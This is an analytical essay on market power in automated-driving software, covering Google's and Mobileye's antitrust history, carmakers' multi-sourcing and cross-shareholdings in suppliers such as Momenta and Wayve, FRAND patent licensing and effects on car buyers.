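Phone makers have already dealt with a dominant software supplier. Google required those that wanted its app store to install its search app and browser as well. Partly for this, the European Commission fined Google €4.34 billion in 2018, which a court later cut to €4.125 billion.

Germany's cartel office, the Bundeskartellamt, found something similar in cars. Google licensed its maps, app store and voice assistant to carmakers only as a bundle, which the office argued reduced rivals' chances of selling individual services. In its *Google Automotive Services proceeding*, the office objected to three other practices. Google gave some carmakers a share of advertising revenue if they installed no rival assistant, required them to display its services prominently, and limited how well those services worked with competing ones (Bundeskartellamt (2023)).

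Google agreed in April 2025 to license the services separately, drop the restrictive terms and make its products work with others. The commitments formally cover cars that are or may be registered in Germany. But the Bundeskartellamt expects them to apply much more widely, because carmakers design these systems for many countries at once (*Google will stop restricting competition in connection with Google Automotive Services*, 2025). CRA, whose economists advised on the case, compares it to the Android decision.

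The mapmaker TomTom complained in August 2021, according to Digital Policy Alert, and the decision came 44 months later. Momenta's system spread from a few car models to dozens in less time, so a similar case could end after the market had settled. CarSifu's *Google lifts restrictions on digital car products* (2025) notes that it was also unclear whether carmakers would mix services from several companies.

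Mobileye is a more encouraging precedent. In the late 2010s it had an estimated 70% of the world market for camera-based driver assistance, and it sold its chip and software as one package. Carmakers complained that they couldn't change the software. Tesla and NIO stopped using Mobileye, BMW chose Qualcomm in 2022 for its next generation of cars, and Nissan is now turning to Wayve for its new city-driving system. Mobileye lost its dominance mainly in advanced systems, which carmakers most wanted to change. It still ranked third in driving chips for Chinese brands in the first half of 2026, Internet Info Agency reports.

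| Source of power | Google in cars | Mobileye | Driving systems in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sells several products as a bundle | Yes | Yes | Huawei does, others partly |
| Drivers ask for it by name | Yes | No | Rarely, except perhaps Huawei in China |
| Other companies write apps for it | Yes | No | No |
| Carmakers can replace it in the next model | With difficulty | Yes | Usually |

The bundles are similar, but driving systems have no equivalent of the app store. Google's position is strong because drivers want the apps, and developers write apps for the system that drivers have. A driving system can still improve with data from other cars, but a rival can collect data too.

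So Mobileye is the better comparison for now. But its history doesn't guarantee that today's leaders will lose customers. Tesla and BMW could afford to leave Mobileye, and they had a new technology to switch to, neural networks on powerful general-purpose chips.

### What limits a supplier's power

Carmakers in China already commonly buy automated-driving systems from more than one supplier. 鑫椤汽车's lists show that in 2025 Chery used urban NOA from Huawei, Momenta, Horizon, and the partnership of WeRide and Bosch in different models. Audi used Huawei's system in one electric car and Momenta's in another.

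Using a second supplier adds costs, because the carmaker has to integrate and test both systems. If the extra work costs $12 million, about the average value of Momenta's unfinished development contracts, it adds $24 a car over 500,000 cars. A second supplier is then worthwhile if competition lowers the fee by more than $24 a car. The extra cost is $240 a car over 50,000 cars, almost as much as the fee.

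The threat of in-house development also works better for large carmakers. A carmaker planning to equip N cars won't pay a fee above m + (F − I)/N, which is the break-even formula rearranged. The table gives this limit for two development costs (F), again with $200 million for integration (I) and $100 per car in running costs (m). It leaves out the cost of continuing development.

| Cars to equip | Highest fee if development costs $750 million | Highest fee if it costs $500 million |
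|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | $1,200 | $700 |
| 1 million | $650 | $400 |
| 3 million | $283 | $200 |

An open model that makes development cheaper would therefore limit the fees suppliers could charge even carmakers that never use it. Nvidia's Alpamayo is the best-known attempt. Its first release, in January 2026, included a simulator, more than 1,700 hours of recorded driving, and a model of about 10 billion parameters that produces written explanations of its driving decisions. Nvidia intends developers to distil the model into a smaller one for use in a car.

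A carmaker that uses Alpamayo still has to adapt it to its own cameras, test it and get it approved, and much of the money goes into that work. Alpamayo's recordings amount to about a fifth of the largest dataset in Nvidia's own scaling study. Nvidia released the first model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, only for non-commercial use, so a carmaker couldn't simply put them in cars for sale.

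Alpamayo may also strengthen Nvidia. Nvidia can give away driving models and make money from the chips that train and run them, much as Google gave away Android and made money from advertising. Suppliers such as Momenta would face more competition, but in-house developers might become more dependent on Nvidia. Carmakers can limit this risk by testing early whether a model derived from Alpamayo runs well on a chip from one of Nvidia's competitors.

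European law may also offer some help. In 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a dominant company can abuse its position by refusing an app access to a platform designed for other companies' products, even if the app could survive without it. The case concerned Google's refusal to let an electric-car charging app work with Android Auto, its system for showing phone apps on a car's screen. Chip platforms for driving are also designed for other companies' products, so a dominant chipmaker that blocked rival driving software might break the law, although no court seems to have applied the ruling to a chipmaker.

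### When rivals own the same supplier

Carmakers can protect themselves by buying part of a supplier. BYD became a shareholder in Momenta when Momenta went public, joining other carmakers that owned shares. Mercedes, Nissan and Stellantis own shares in Wayve. A carmaker that owns shares in its supplier gets back part of what it pays in fees and may learn early if the supplier is in trouble.

But joint ownership by rivals can raise prices for car buyers. Suppose ten equal carmakers each own a tenth of a supplier and together raise its fee from $300 to $1,000. As a group they lose nothing, because the extra money comes back as dividends. But each carmaker pays $1,000 for every additional car it sells and gets only $100 of that back. All ten therefore have a reason to charge more for their cars, as if they had agreed to do so.

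Today's stakes don't work like this. Each carmaker owns a minority of its supplier's shares, and Momenta's shares carry unequal voting rights, so its shareholders can't set the fee simply by combining their stakes. Stellantis and Nissan would also have to persuade Wayve's other investors, including chipmakers that want to sell as many chips as possible.

Information sharing is a more realistic concern. A supplier knows its customers' launch dates, expected volumes and planned features months or years ahead. If a carmaker's representative on the supplier's board could see a rival's plans, the two carmakers might compete less even without agreeing to. The supplier can prevent this by keeping each customer's plans from the board and from engineers who work for other brands.

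Carmakers that own shares in a supplier might also want it to refuse other carmakers or serve them late. SAIC is Momenta's largest institutional shareholder, and Momenta owns part of SAIC's brand IM Motors, which uses only Momenta for advanced driving, according to Gasgoo. This prevents other suppliers from selling such systems to IM, but the effect is small because IM made only 18% of the cars with Momenta's urban system in 2025. Momenta would lose most of its business if it refused SAIC's rivals.

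Mercedes and Uber each own shares in both Momenta and Wayve. An investor in two competitors gains less when one takes business from the other. Economists disagree about how much common ownership matters. Momenta and Wayve still sell mostly in different regions, but their shared investors would matter more if the two began competing for the same European contracts and Mercedes had a say in both companies' prices.

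### Common standards and joint development

Competition law generally allows rivals to write technical standards together, as long as the process is open and companies can get access to the result. But a standard may involve standard-essential patents, which China's 2024 guidelines on such patents define as indispensable for implementing a standard. Nobody can meet the standard without a licence to these patents, so their owners could demand very high fees.

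Standards bodies therefore usually ask patent owners to license on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory (FRAND) terms. Suppose a standard for radio messages between cars needed a method that Mobileye had patented. Under a FRAND commitment, Mobileye would have to offer Wayve a licence on reasonable terms and couldn't charge Wayve more than a similar company just because Wayve is a rival. The Chinese guidelines aim to balance the interests of patent owners and users, and consider whether the owner disclosed its patents and kept its promises.

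FRAND terms don't set a price, and fees that each look reasonable can add up. If 20 patent owners each charged $5 a car, the total would be $100, more than a third of Momenta's estimated fee. Companies also argue about who should pay. Nokia and Daimler spent about two years in court over mobile-phone patents used in cars before settling in 2021. The dispute was partly about whether Daimler or its suppliers needed the licence.

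A FRAND commitment covers only patents that a standard needs. Momenta's driving model wouldn't become a standard in this sense even if every carmaker wanted it because it was the best, so Momenta could still refuse to license it or charge brands different fees, subject only to the general rules on dominance.

EU competition law automatically exempts many joint research and development agreements between competitors if their combined share of the relevant market is no more than 25%. Above that, the companies have to judge for themselves whether the agreement's benefits outweigh its harm. S-CORE is fairly safe legally because its code is open to everyone and the partners still compete on how their cars drive.

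The main danger is that companies will agree not to improve. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for colluding with Daimler on cleaning diesel exhaust. Daimler escaped a fine by revealing the cartel. The three had met legitimately to discuss technology, but they also agreed not to compete by cleaning exhaust better than the law required. Carmakers that share a driving system could be tempted to do the same, for example by agreeing that none of them will offer hands-free city driving before 2030. Agreeing on a minimum following distance doesn't carry this risk, since each carmaker remains free to exceed it.

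### What car buyers gain and lose

Licensing has so far made advanced driver assistance cheaper. Urban NOA is now reaching cars priced around 150,000 yuan, according to Internet Info Agency, and Gasgoo's *The Next Battle for High-End Intelligent Driving Lies Below RMB 150,000* (2026) predicts that competition will next move to cars below that price. Momenta's average fee has fallen while its research spending has grown, a sign that it still worries about competitors.

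Prices may rise once weaker suppliers have closed. But even if Momenta doubled its fee and carmakers passed on the whole increase, a 150,000-yuan car would cost only about 1.3% more. At its recent volume, Momenta needs a fee of about $470 to cover its costs, so authorities would struggle to call a moderate increase abusive.

Slower improvement would be a bigger loss and harder to notice, because nobody sees the crashes that a better system would have prevented. A dominant supplier could save money by retraining its model once a year instead of every few months, and its customers would have nothing better to compare it with. Authorities can't measure such a slowdown with an HHI, so they would need to track how quickly each system improves on the same tests.

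Buyers would also have less choice than the number of brands suggests. Someone who dislikes how one car brakes might switch brands and end up with the same software. Drivers can't replace a driving system the way they can replace tyres, and few dealers advertise who wrote it. A label naming the supplier and the software version would at least let buyers know whether two cars drive differently.
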